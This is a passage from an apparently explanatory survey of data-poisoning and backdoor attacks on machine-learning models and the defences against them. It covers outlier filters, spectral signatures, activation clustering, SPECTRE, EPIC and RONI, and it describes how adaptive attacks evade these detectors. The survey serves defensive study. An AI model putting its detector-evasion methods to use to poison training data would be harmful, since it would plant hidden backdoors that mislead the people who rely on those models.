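On Enron, the defender discarded about 213 emails in total, more than the attacker had added. A good detector could have removed nearly all of the poison if the attacker had divided it between the classes.

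The results differ greatly between datasets. The attack failed on the handwritten 1s and 7s, as an earlier bound on the damage had predicted. Koh and colleagues suspect that Enron and IMDB are easier to attack because they have more features and a straight boundary separates their classes less cleanly, but they leave the question open. The attacks in the table also differ, since the Enron and IMDB figures come from the strongest of the three attacks, which the team did not report for the other two datasets.

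Clustering the poisoned points made a large difference. A simpler attack on Enron kept its points within the class-centre and slab thresholds but left them scattered, and it could not raise the error above 10%. That attack also lacked some other refinements, so clustering may not account for the whole gap. An older method clustered its points but ignored the training loss. It also got no further than 10% because the loss detector caught too many of them.

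Koh and colleagues call the class-centre score essential, since without it the attacker could place poison arbitrarily far away and change the model at will. The slab score lowered the error by a few percentage points on every dataset, which mattered most where the error was already low. With 1% poison and no slab detector, the attack reached 4% error even on the 1s and 7s. The loss score also lowered the error on Enron by a few points, though this was partly luck. Word counts must be whole numbers, so the attacker's method sometimes rounded a count of 0.01 up to 1, which could make an inconspicuous email fit the model badly. The nearest-neighbour and SVD detectors contributed almost nothing.

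In attacks against the class-centre detector, stronger regularization (a heavier penalty on large weights) generally led to higher error, even though it limits how much any single sample can change the model. A heavily regularized model couldn't fit both the poison and the clean data, and it fitted the clean data worse. When the defender made the penalty ten times weaker than the attacker expected, the least robust of the three attacks caused less than 10% error, but the strongest still caused 22%.

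These attacks are far from collectively inconspicuous. The spam filter's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 76.3%, a PDR of 0.79, and the PDR for the film reviews was 0.80. StingRay's average PDRs ranged from 0.97 to 1.00. Koh and colleagues say that two of the three methods could also target a few chosen inputs, which might leave overall performance intact. They did not test this, so their results don't show that an attacker can get past these detectors and a performance check at once. The poison is also not clean-label.

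### What the attacker had to know

Koh and colleagues gave the attacker the clean training data, the test data and the details of the defender's training procedure. They justified this with the computer security principle that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. Few real attackers would have all this information.

The test data helped the attacker but was not essential. In a later repeat of the Enron attacks without it, the attacker optimised the poison against the clean training data instead. The strongest attack then caused 19.0% error, down from 23.7% with the test data, and the weakest caused 10.9%, down from 18.3%. The attacker still needed the clean training data, which in practice may be harder to get than a description of the model.

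When the attacker made wrong assumptions about the model, the effect depended on the detector. In one test, the defender stopped training after a single pass through the data, and in another, the defender used a different loss function from the one the attacker had planned for. All three attacks remained effective against four of the detectors, but the training loss detector now reduced the damage considerably. This makes sense because the attacker can calculate distances from the data alone but has to predict the defender's model to know which samples it will fit. Koh and colleagues advise the attacker to leave a wider safety margin. The result also gives defenders a reason to keep their training method secret, though Koh and colleagues did not test how well the loss score would work against an attacker who had allowed for not knowing the method.

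### Attacks that ignore the detector

Outlier removal works much better when the attacker has not planned for it. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues tested it in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) against attacks that researchers then called "optimal". In these attacks, the attacker chooses the poisoned samples that do the most damage to the learning algorithm, with almost no limits on how strange they may look.

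In a demonstration with two features, the damage from a single poison instance kept growing with its distance from the genuine data, so the attacker's method moved the instance outwards until it reached the edge of the permitted range. Attacks of this kind therefore tend to produce outliers.

Paudice and colleagues fitted one detector per class to trusted samples rather than to the mixed data. They set a threshold that, for example, 99% of the trusted samples would score below, and discarded every new sample that scored above it. This removes the need to guess how much poison there is. They compared five detectors, three of which used distances to neighbours, on a spam dataset and on handwritten 1s and 7s. The attacker added poison equal to 20% of the training set.

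| Dataset | Error without poison | With poison, no filter | With poison, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (spam) | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.1–13.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten 1s and 7s) | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0–15.5% |

The ranges cover all five detectors and several thresholds. The best filters removed practically all of the damage on the spam data, but on the digits even the best filter left the error nearly twice as high as it was without poison. The local outlier factor, which compares how densely samples are packed around a point and around its neighbours, gave the best result on the spam data and the worst on the digits. Paudice and colleagues think this is because density is harder to estimate with the digits' 784 features than with the spam data's 54.

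They also tried a much cruder attack on the spam data, reversing the labels of randomly chosen training samples. Without a filter, it caused 18.0% error, slightly less than the optimal attack. With one of the neighbour-based filters, it still caused 14.9% error, whereas the same filter reduced the optimal attack's error to 11.6%. The relabelled emails were genuine, so on average they lay closer to their new class than the optimal poison did.

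The two studies are compatible, and they differ in more than whether the attacker knows about the detector. Trusted data removes one of the blind spots, because a detector that measures distances only to trusted samples doesn't count copies of a poison instance as neighbours, so clustering them doesn't help the attacker. An attacker could still stay inside the threshold, but Paudice and colleagues did not test this. One of their two datasets was also the pair of digits on which Koh and colleagues' attacks failed.

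Trusted data also takes work to obtain. Paudice and colleagues suggest that a defender could check a small fraction of the data by hand, but in their experiments they gave the detector as many trusted samples as the classifier had for training, 200 for the spam data and 800 for the digits. A defender with that much clean data could train on it and ignore the rest. Koh and colleagues make the same general point about trusted data, and consider it an open question whether a defender with only a small amount could stop an attacker without discarding good samples that look unfamiliar.

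### A distance test against backdoors

An attacker doesn't always need to know the detector to get past it. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face recognition systems without knowing the model or the rest of the training data. They aimed to make the system identify an intruder as someone else, such as an employee allowed into a building. The trigger was a single photograph and its close variants in one version of the attack, and a pair of glasses blended faintly into the poisoned pictures in another.

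To test whether a defender could find the poison, Chen and colleagues computed the average of the entire training set of about 600,000 pictures, measured each picture's distance from it and removed the farthest 5%, or around 30,000. The removed pictures included no poison instances from either version. The system's accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed, so the attack was also collectively inconspicuous.

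The test was weaker than any that Koh and colleagues used on labelled classes, because it measured the distance from one overall average and ignored the labels. In the two-word spam example, the overall average is (2.5, 3) if the classes are equally large. The mislabelled email B is only 2.5 away from it, as far as the average legitimate email, while the harmless but wordy email A is 5.6 away. Ignoring the labels similarly helped the poisoned face pictures avoid detection, because they still showed faces and were harmful only in combination with somebody else's name.

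The small number of poison instances also limits what the result can show. The single-photograph attack needed only five, and a filter that discarded 5% of the pictures at random would miss all five 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so a score that was pure noise would probably have produced the same result. The blended-glasses attack gives better evidence because it needed 57 poison instances to succeed more than 90% of the time with some patterns, and a random filter would miss all 57 only about 5% of the time. The poisoned pictures were therefore probably less unusual than average by this measure, or at least no more unusual.

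Chen and colleagues also considered whether a defender could count the samples with each label and look for a person with suspiciously many pictures. This failed too, because the clean data contained far more pictures of some people than of others.

### Network traffic

Network traffic is harder for an attacker to poison than photographs, because it has to obey the rules of network protocols and many of its features depend on each other. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) tested a clean-label backdoor against models that detect malicious traffic. The main dataset came from a university network and included traffic from a botnet, a group of infected computers under an attacker's control. The models' inputs were totals and counts for each computer over 30-second periods, such as the number of bytes it sent or connections it opened, rather than records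 of individual connections.

The attacker added a set of extra connections as the trigger, first to harmless traffic in the training data and later to botnet traffic. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the best version of the attack succeeded 95% of the time against a model built from decision trees. The F1 score on clean data fell by less than 0.037 on average across poisoning rates and ways of choosing the trigger. The clean models scored 0.93 to 0.96, so the PDR was at least about 0.96.

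Severi and colleagues then looked for the poison with an Isolation Forest. This detector repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features and gives high outlier scores to samples that take few splits to separate from the rest. They fitted it to a clean tenth of the training data, so the poison could not affect the fit. It still performed very poorly, with F1 scores between 0.012 and 0.019.

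The Isolation Forest's F1 score was no better than that of a defender who flagged every sample, assuming that 1% of the samples it examined were poisoned, as in the training data. Such a defender would have a precision of 0.01 and a recall of 1, and therefore an F1 score of about 0.02.

The detector's ranking of the samples was somewhat more informative than its binary labels. Severi and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds. A random ranking would score about 0.01 under the same assumption, and the detector scored between 0.045 and 0.099. The poisoned samples looked slightly unusual on average, but a defender who filtered by these scores would have discarded mostly clean traffic. Severi and colleagues call the attacks "highly inconspicuous in feature space", which is fair for this detector at any practical threshold.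 They did not try the class-specific scores that Koh and colleagues found most useful.

The failure probably happened because the attacker built the trigger from existing traffic. The attacker picked the features that mattered most to the model, found a real sample with suitable values, and then looked for real connections that would reproduce them. Poisoned samples made this way need not contain any extreme values.

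Severi and colleagues also designed two triggers to be stealthier. One used fewer connections, and the other used artificial connections generated with a statistical model of how the fields in a traffic log depend on each other. The smaller trigger was always harder for the Isolation Forest to find than the original, but its success rate against a neural network was about 40%, compared with 70% for the original. The artificial trigger kept a success rate above 70% but was not consistently harder to find, and in one of three comparisons the detector ranked it as clearly more suspicious than the original.

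The triggers ranked in the opposite order when Severi and colleagues checked the raw connection logs. They compared how often each value occurred in the poisoned and clean training data, and the artificial trigger made the smallest difference. All three triggers changed the data less than the natural drift between the training and test periods did. This comparison favors the attacker, because the two training sets were identical except for the small share that was poisoned.

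## Outlier detection in a neural network's internal features

A neural network processes a picture in layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, and the last layer uses the result to assign a label. The numbers that enter the last layer are the network's internal features. They mostly describe whatever the network has learned to use, such as wings or fur, rather than individual pixels. Two pictures with almost the same pixels can therefore have very different internal features, so a poison instance that looks normal to outlier detectors run on input features may be easy to find from its internal features.

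### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues built an attack on this gap in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. In feature collision, the attacker changes a base instance, such as a picture of a dog, until its internal features nearly match those of the target instance, such as a picture of a fish. The poison instance p is the picture that minimises

‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

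where f gives a picture's internal features, t is the target and b is the base. The first term draws p towards the fish in internal features. The second keeps it close to the dog in pixels, so that a person still labels it "dog". The number β sets the balance between the two.

The attack works best on transfer learning, where the owner takes a network trained by someone else and retrains only its last layer. The internal features then stay fixed, and the last layer has to fit a point labelled "dog" that lies among the fish. Fitting that point moves the decision boundary, and the target next to it ends up on the dog side too. One poison instance among about 1,800 training pictures was enough in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. Accuracy on other pictures was 99.5% before the attack and fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. The retrained layer had more weights than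 there were training pictures, so it could fit almost any single picture, and Shafahi and colleagues do not expect perfect success in general.

When the owner retrained every layer, a single poison instance failed. Retraining adjusted the early layers until the poison's internal features were back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. The attacker then needed about 50 poison instances that also shared some visible features with the target, and the attack succeeded about 60% of the time. Training on the poison can therefore hide it from a defender, because the same image may be an outlier in the features of a network trained on clean data but not in those of a network trained on the poisoned set.

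### Checking the neighbours' labels

A successful feature collision leaves an image labelled "dog" surrounded by images of fish in the network's feature space. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses this to detect poisoned samples. For each training sample, the defender finds the k nearest neighbours in feature space and discards the sample if another label is more common among those neighbours than the sample's own.

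If k is too small, poison instances can make each other look normal. When 50 of them lie close to one target and k = 20, a poison instance's nearest neighbours may all be other poison with the same label. With k above 100, at most 49 of the neighbours can be poison, so the fish are in the majority. Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the size of the largest class, so that the defender doesn't need to know how much poison there is. With a much larger k, an ordinary sample's neighbours include too many samples from other classes, and the defender starts to throw away good data.

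They tested the neighbour check on CIFAR-10, using 16 sets of 50 feature-collision poison instances that had all worked against an undefended network. It removed 799 of the 800 instances, along with 0.6% of the clean images, and stopped every attack. A class-centre score on the same internal features, set to discard 1% of the images, found only 395, because the poison was not especially far from the centre of its labelled class even though its nearest neighbours belonged to another class. Against another attack, which surrounds the target with five poison instances, both methods found nearly all the poison, but the class-centre score discarded 9.1% of the clean images and the neighbour check 4.3%.

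These results depend on a network that the defender had already trained on clean data. Without one, the defender has to take the features from a network that the poison may have changed. Shafahi and colleagues' experiment suggests that the poison's features could by then have moved back among those of its own class.

The check also needs enough clean samples of the target's class to outnumber the poison. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which presents a stronger attack of the same kind, reports that most poison instances passed undetected when they outnumbered that class. In one of its tests, stopping the attack completely required discarding more than 70 samples, 45 of them clean. Peri and colleagues suggest copying the samples of small classes until all classes are the same size. This restored near-perfect protection in their tests, but those used only five poison instances at a time.

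### A direction that the poison shares

The neighbour check tests samples one at a time. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a trace that poisoned samples leave as a group. They studied dirty-label backdoors created with, for example, marked pictures of planes labelled "bird". The network learns to respond strongly to the mark because it indicates the label "bird", and this response appears in the internal features of every poisoned sample.

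The defender trains a network on all the data, poison included, and takes one label at a time. They compute the average m of the internal features of all samples with that label and find the direction v in which those features vary most. Each sample's outlier score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

score = ((f(x) − m) · v)²

The defender discards the samples with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch.

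Suppose a class has 5,000 clean pictures and 500 poison instances, with 1,000 internal features that each vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The trigger shifts every poison instance by 5 in the same direction. A clean picture is about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 from the centre and a poison instance about √1,025 ≈ 32.0, so no poison instance stands out by its distance. But the variance along the trigger's direction is about 3, compared with 1 in every other direction. If the defender scores each picture by its squared distance from the centre along the trigger's direction, the poison instances average roughly 20 and the clean pictures about 1.

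Koh and colleagues' SVD detector flags points that lie far from the main directions of the data, so a large group of poison instances could evade it by pulling those directions towards itself. Spectral signatures use the same decomposition but flag samples that lie far along the strongest direction, so the same shift exposes the group.

Tran and colleagues proved that the score separates poison from clean samples if

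‖difference between the two averages‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where ε is the poison's share of the class and σ² is the largest variance in any direction within either group. With 5% poison, the averages have to be √120 ≈ 11 standard deviations apart, and with 1% poison about 24. For a single poison instance among 900 dogs, the figure is about 74. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the example above does not meet it and the method would still work there. It does show how an attacker benefits from using less poison.

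Tran and colleagues tested filtering on eight pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with a single pixel or a small shape as the trigger. When they planted 500 poison instances, filtering left at most seven. When they planted 250, it left none in four of the eight cases and 57 in the worst case. After retraining, the trigger worked at most about one percentage point more often than on a network trained without poison. The same method failed when applied directly to pixels, because the trigger's signal was too weak before the network amplified it.

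A performance test would not have caught any of these attacks. The poisoned networks were 92.2% to 92.9% accurate on clean pictures, and an unpoisoned one was 92.7% accurate. The poison was collectively inconspicuous, but the poisoned samples all shared a conspicuous direction in the network's internal features. Keeping the PDR at 1 does not hide that direction.

This defense also removes clean data. The defender discards one and a half times the number of poisoned pictures they expect, and does so in every class because they don't know which one the attacker chose. A guess of 250 means discarding 375 pictures from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

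### Two clusters under one label

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from a similar idea. A poisoned network may give the same label to an ordinary speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with a sticky note on it. It recognises the first by its usual features and the second by the features of a stop sign plus the note, so the internal features for images given that label should form two clusters.

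To find poisoned samples, the defender reduces the internal features of each class to ten dimensions and divides the samples into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means always returns two groups, even for clean data, so the defender needs a further test. The most reliable one was to train a new network without the suspect group and use it to classify that group. If the new network labels most of the "speed-limit signs" as stop signs, they are probably poison. Comparing the groups' sizes takes less computation. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, whereas classes with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15.

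On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the clustering sorted 99.97% of samples correctly. Clustering the raw pixels sorted 58.6% correctly, little better than chance. The method made no errors on traffic signs or on film reviews, where the trigger was an odd word at the end of the text. The groups also helped a person check the result, because the average picture of the suspect speed-limit group was recognisably a stop sign with a note on it. That is much quicker to spot than one mislabelled sign among thousands of correct ones.

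However, the attacks were easy to detect, since they were all dirty-label and used 10% to 33% poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues think their method works because the poison still resembles its original class, which the network has learned to tell apart from the class on the label. A clean-label poison instance belongs to the class on its label, so it would not form a second cluster for this reason.

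### Correcting for ordinary variation

Spectral signatures fail when clean data varies more in some other direction than the poisoned dataset varies in the direction of the trigger. Suppose that clean pictures of deer have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction, perhaps between light and dark backgrounds, and of 1 in the direction of the trigger. Adding 500 poisoned pictures shifted by 5 in the trigger direction raises the variance there from 1 to about 3. The variance in the first direction is 100, so the defender scores pictures along that direction and discards unusual but harmless deer.

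*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) rescales the data to remove this difference. It divides the values along each direction by the clean samples' standard deviation in that direction, which turns the variances of 100 and 3 into 1 and 3 and makes the poison's direction the strongest. The defender does not know which samples are clean, so SPECTRE estimates the standard deviations with a robust estimator, a statistical method that limits how far a minority of bad samples can move the result. It then scores each sample by a compromise between its position along the strongest direction and its distance over all directions, because some attacks spread the poison over several directions.

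Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE mainly on pictures of trucks labelled "deer". With 125 poison instances and a single-pixel trigger, the attack succeeded 63% of the time. Filtering with spectral signatures raised this to 83%, because it removed clean deer and kept the poison. Filtering with SPECTRE instead lowered it to zero, and across 15 such experiments no attack succeeded more than 0.4% of the time after SPECTRE was used. Much of this improvement came from the robust estimator. The same score found none of the 125 poison instances without rescaling, 51 when the defender rescaled with the ordinary variances, and 124 with the robust ones.

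SPECTRE also removed every poison instance in nine tests of a clean-label backdoor. In the six tests with 125 or 62 poison instances, spectral signatures found at most 28 of them and a version of the clustering method at most 24.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Tran and colleagues, who removed most or all of the poison in tests with 250 poison instances. Hayase and colleagues found that the same method only reduced the success rate of a single-pixel attack from 89% to 88%. Both groups used CIFAR-10 and similar networks, so small details such as the pair of classes and the position of the pixel may matter a great deal. Success against one trigger is therefore weak evidence that a detector is reliable.

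SPECTRE requires the defender to supply the share of poisoned samples, but it can work out which class the attacker chose, and did so correctly for every attack with a success rate above 33%. It may also need a fair amount of data. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on distilled training sets, which condense a large dataset into a few artificial pictures. SPECTRE worked on one dataset, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on another.

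### Poison that stands alone

Harmful samples do not always form a group. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) examines gradients, which determine how each sample changes the network's weights during training. To make the network mislabel the target, the poison has to change the weights roughly as the target itself would if it were in the training data with the wrong label.

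Few poisoned samples are effective. In one attack that used 500 on a network trained from scratch, 8% were responsible for its success, and the attack would have worked without the rest. Each effective sample started from a different base image and had to move far from its own class to imitate the target. Early in training, its gradient was therefore unlike those of its class and those of the other effective samples.

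The defence, EPIC, removes such isolated samples while the network is training. Every few passes through the data, it picks representatives from each class, typically 10% to 30% of the class's samples, and assigns each remaining sample to the representative with the most similar gradient. It then drops any representative with no other samples assigned to it. The defender doesn't need clean data or an estimate of the amount of poison.

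Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman compared EPIC with three of the earlier detectors on 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. They used gradient matching, a clean-label targeted attack, to poison 1% of the pictures. The figures are for a short training run of 40 passes through the data.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% |
| Neighbour label check | 21% | 91.9% |
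| Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.1% |
| Activation clustering | 9% | 84.2% |
| EPIC (10% representatives) | 2.7% | 90.9% |

The neighbour check had stopped every feature collision, but it had almost no effect on this different attack, where the defender had no clean network to take the features from. Activation clustering stopped more attacks but lowered accuracy by eight points, which suggests that it discarded a lot of good data. In a full training run of 200 passes, EPIC reduced the attack's success rate from 45% to 2.3% and accuracy from 95.0% to 92.5%.

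An attacker could try to evade EPIC by giving the effective poison instances similar gradients, so that none is isolated. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman expect this to require a lot of computation and to weaken the attack, but they left it for future work. Such poison might also be easier to detect with methods that look for groups, although instances with similar gradients don't necessarily have similar internal features.

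### When poison does not separate

Apart from EPIC, these detectors assume that poisoned and clean samples are separated in a network's internal features. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) gave early evidence that this assumption can fail. It tested spectral signatures on a backdoor whose trigger is not visible in the training pictures. The defender knew which class was poisoned and discarded 135 pictures from it, more than the 100 poisoned pictures it contained. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 was poisoned. Discarding 15% of the class at random would have caught about 15, so the poisoned pictures must have scored as more ordinary than the clean ones.

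In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) found a way for an attacker who controls only the data to get around the method of Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, who had seen no obvious way to do so. In a standard backdoor, the network responds strongly to the trigger because the trigger alone decides the label. In the attacks by Qi, Xie and colleagues, some of the planted pictures contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the network has to combine the trigger with the ordinary content of the picture. The triggers in the training data also vary and are weaker than the one the attacker uses later, so the poison instances have less in common.

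Qi and colleagues compared two such attacks with six older ones on CIFAR-10, using 150 mislabelled or clean-label poison instances each time. One new attack blended a faint image into the pictures, and the other added small patches. They tested three detectors described above and SCAn, which models how samples normally vary within a class. The table gives the share of the poison each detector removed.

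| Detector | Six older attacks | New attack, blended | New attack, patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% | 0% |

SPECTRE had been nearly perfect, but it was nearly useless against the new attacks, which still succeeded 69% and 95% of the time after the defender had filtered the data with it and retrained the network. The network's accuracy on clean pictures was within half a percentage point of an unpoisoned network's, so these attacks were inconspicuous in performance as well.

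Activation clustering and SCAn were already unreliable against the older attacks. Many of their results, each averaged over three runs, are close to 33% or 67%, so these detectors probably found nearly all of the poison in some runs and none in others. A single run that finds no poison is therefore weak evidence that the data is clean.

The correctly labelled pictures in the new attacks weaken the backdoor. Adding 450 of them to the blended attack lowered its success rate from 89% to 57%. SPECTRE removed 67% of the poison when there were none of these pictures, and no poison when there were 200 or more. The attacks also have to stay small, because with 1,000 poison instances the network again learned the trigger strongly and the detectors' performance began to recover.

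With the new attacks, poisoned instances were closer to clean ones than with older attacks, but the two groups still differed. Qi and colleagues found this by using the true list of poisoned instances, which a real defender does not have, to find the best possible dividing line. They left open whether an attacker who controls only the data can remove the difference altogether.

An attacker who also controls training can make the network represent poisoned and clean samples similarly. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested ten networks with such backdoors, using detectors that examine a finished network instead of its training data. An existing detector recognised none of them, and the improved version recognised 40%.

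### Detection with a few clean pictures

Newer detectors can do much better if the defender has a small amount of trusted data. *SCR* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) uses 30 clean pictures per class. For each training sample, it finds the mixture of clean pictures from the same class that best reproduces the sample's internal features, then subtracts that mixture to leave only what the clean pictures cannot reproduce.

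Because 30 pictures cannot cover everything that is normal for a class, a clean sample can also have a large remainder. SCR therefore looks for a direction that many remainders in one class share. If the shift in this direction is much stronger in one class than in the others, the defender scores that class's samples along the direction and discards those that score higher than the clean pictures would.

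Yang, Huang and colleagues tested twelve backdoor attacks, four of them clean-label, on CIFAR-10. On two datasets with more classes, they tested only the attacks that still worked there. On each dataset, SCR found more than 99.5% of the poisoned samples on average and wrongly flagged less than 2% of the clean ones. It had a higher average detection rate than eight other detectors, including SPECTRE and SCAn. After the defender removed the flagged samples and retrained the model, the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average, and accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of what a perfect filter would have given.

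The twelve attacks included Qi and colleagues' blended attack. If SCR found more than 99.5% of the poisoned samples on average across the twelve attacks, it must have found at least 94% in each, even if all the misses came from one attack. SPECTRE had found 7% in Qi and colleagues' own test of the blended attack.

The two tests probably differed in difficulty, though. Yang, Huang and colleagues included only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time, and the blended attack had reached only 76.5% with Qi and colleagues' settings. Yang, Huang and colleagues also typically poisoned 1% or 5% of the data, and more poison makes this attack easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, those rates amount to 500 or 2,500 pictures, compared with Qi and colleagues' 150 mislabelled ones.

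SCR also assumes that the attacker has chosen a single class for the backdoor, since it finds that class by comparing it with the rest. It also needs a group of poisoned samples that share a direction. The single altered dog image that made a network misclassify a fish had no such group, so a defender would have a better chance of catching it with the neighbour check and a clean network.

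## Testing what each training sample does to performance

All the detectors described so far judge a sample by its features, such as word counts, pixels or a network's internal features. A defender can also test a sample's negative impact, the harm that training on it does to the model. The test works only if the sample does measurable harm by itself.

### Reject On Negative Impact

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues introduced this test as Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). To check a new email, the defender randomly draws 20 training emails and 50 test emails from the mail they already have. They train one spam filter on the 20 emails and another on those 20 plus the new one, then count how many more test emails the second filter gets wrong. They repeat this for five draws and reject the new email if the average increase in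 errors exceeds a threshold.

The training sets have to be small for the effect to be measurable, because a single email can change a filter a lot in a set of 21 but usually not in a set of 10,000.

Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam emails and seven versions of the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. RONI caught every attack email and rejected no ordinary spam. On average, each attack email reduced the number of legitimate test emails the filter recognised by at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4, so any threshold between these numbers separates the two groups.

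The gap is narrower than the perfect score suggests, because some non-attack spam did almost two thirds as much damage as the mildest attack email. The experiment also didn't test RONI on any legitimate emails, so it doesn't show how many RONI would reject. Nelson and colleagues described the experiment as preliminary.

RONI failed against the other attack, which aimed at one chosen email. For example, a contractor who wants a customer's spam filter to block a competitor's bid could send the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the competitor's name and products. In tests on 20 target emails, sending 300 such messages changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets, even when the attacker guessed only 30% of each target's words. RONI couldn't distinguish these messages from ordinary spam because they make the filter misclassify an email that hasn't arrived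 yet, so it isn't among the 50 test emails.

### Starting from a known mistake

Suciu and colleagues adapted RONI for an owner who has already discovered a wrong prediction. For example, users might report that a malware detector lets a certain malicious app through. The owner can then use the adapted version, targeted RONI, to look for the training samples that cause this one mistake.

The owner draws several small subsets of the training data and keeps only those whose models get the target right. They add the sample under test to each subset, retrain, and reject the sample if the share of new models that get the target wrong is above a threshold. After checking the whole training set, they lower the threshold and go through the remaining samples again. The early rounds remove the most harmful samples, which should make the subtler ones easier to detect.

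This retraining is slow. Suciu and colleagues' image classifier had 50,000 training pictures, so either version of RONI would have had to train more than 50,000 neural networks for each threshold. At one minute per network, that would take about five weeks.

The micromodels defence needs far fewer models. Cretu and colleagues proposed it in 2008 for cleaning the training data of network intrusion detectors. It assumes that an attack lasts only a short time. The owner divides the data into time periods, trains a small model on each, and has every model evaluate all the training samples. A majority vote decides which samples are suspicious. If each model covers one month of a year's data and an attacker poisons a single month, the other eleven models can outvote the poisoned one, but an attacker who spreads the poison over the whole year could affect all twelve. The defence also depends on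 accurate timestamps.

### Results against StingRay

Suciu and colleagues tested the three defences against StingRay, which discards poison instances with a high negative impact before the attacker plants them. They had no clean holdout set for RONI, so they used a version that lowers its threshold in rounds. The table shows the share of successful attacks each defence corrected, followed by the PDR after the owner applied it.

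| System | PDR without a defence | RONI | Targeted RONI | Micromodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 0.97 | Too expensive | Too expensive | No reliable timestamps |
| Malware detector | 0.99 | 0%, PDR 0.98 | 15%, PDR 0.98 | Rejected all training data |
| Exploit predictor | 1.00 | 0%, PDR 0.97 | 40%, PDR 0.67 | 0%, PDR 0.33 |
| Breach predictor | 0.98 | Timed out | 20%, PDR 0.96 | 55%, PDR 0.91 |

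RONI corrected no predictions in any experiment where it ran. On the malware detector, it often timed out because it couldn't find small subsets that produced accurate models. Suciu and colleagues therefore used only the 97 successful attacks, out of roughly 860, for which it finished. Targeted RONI corrected 15% of these, or about 15 predictions, and the 97 attacks may not be typical.

Targeted RONI did better on the exploit predictor but reduced the model's performance by a third, while the attack had barely reduced it. Suciu and colleagues give two reasons for the defence's partial success. The attacks used only about seven poison instances each, and the attacker could change only some of the features, which made each instance's effect larger. The defence also measured a higher negative impact for the instances it caught than the attacker had calculated. An attacker could respond by leaving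 a wider safety margin.

Micromodels correctly identified the poison in the exploit data but corrected none of the attacks. The defence also flagged many of the vulnerabilities with a public proof-of-concept exploit (sample code that shows how an attack would work), which made up only 268 of the 4,140 samples in the dataset. The target belonged to this class, so a model that had lost many examples of the class was unlikely to recognise the target.

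The breach predictor suited micromodels better because many of its features describe how an organisation's record changes over time. The defence corrected more than half of the attacks but lowered the model's F1 score from about 59% to 55%. An owner might accept that loss to correct an important prediction, but it is larger than the loss the attack caused.

### Why single-sample tests miss joint effects

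Suppose a model labels the target according to the sign of a number called the margin. When the model is trained on clean data, the target's margin is −1 and its label is correct. An attacker plants 25 poison instances that each add 0.05 to the margin. The margin becomes −1 + 25 × 0.05 = 0.25, and the label flips.

If the owner adds one of these instances to clean data, the margin is −0.95 and the label stays correct. If they remove one from the poisoned data, the margin is 0.20 and the label stays wrong. Neither test changes a prediction, so all 25 instances look harmless. The owner would have to remove six at once to correct the label, since 0.25 − 6 × 0.05 = −0.05. The attack needs only 21 instances, so it still works if a filter removes up to four.

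Training on small subsets doesn't solve the problem. If each sample counts for 30 times as much in a small subset, one poison instance adds 1.5 to the margin and flips the label. But a clean sample that normally adds 0.05 also adds 1.5, so the test can't distinguish them.

### Where to set the threshold

The owner could measure the margin instead of the label and would then see that each poison instance adds 0.05. But clean samples also affect the margin. Suppose there are 10,000 clean samples, and each changes the margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. An owner who rejects every sample that adds at least 0.05 removes all the poison and about 1,600 clean samples. The attacker can then switch to 50 instances that add 0.025 each. To catch these, the owner has to halve the threshold, which also removes about 3,100 clean samples.

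When Suciu and colleagues lowered the threshold on the malware detector, both versions of RONI caught a steadily rising share of the poison, and targeted RONI caught more than the original. Both also rejected more clean apps and missed most of the poison instances with a low negative impact. However, the attacker could not fully control an instance's negative impact, because they could estimate it only on the part of the training data they had. Some instances did more harm than expected on the full set.

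Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, describe the same dilemma for data sanitization in general. They note that an owner who knows the target can adjust the threshold to that attack, for example by rejecting samples until the target gets its correct label.

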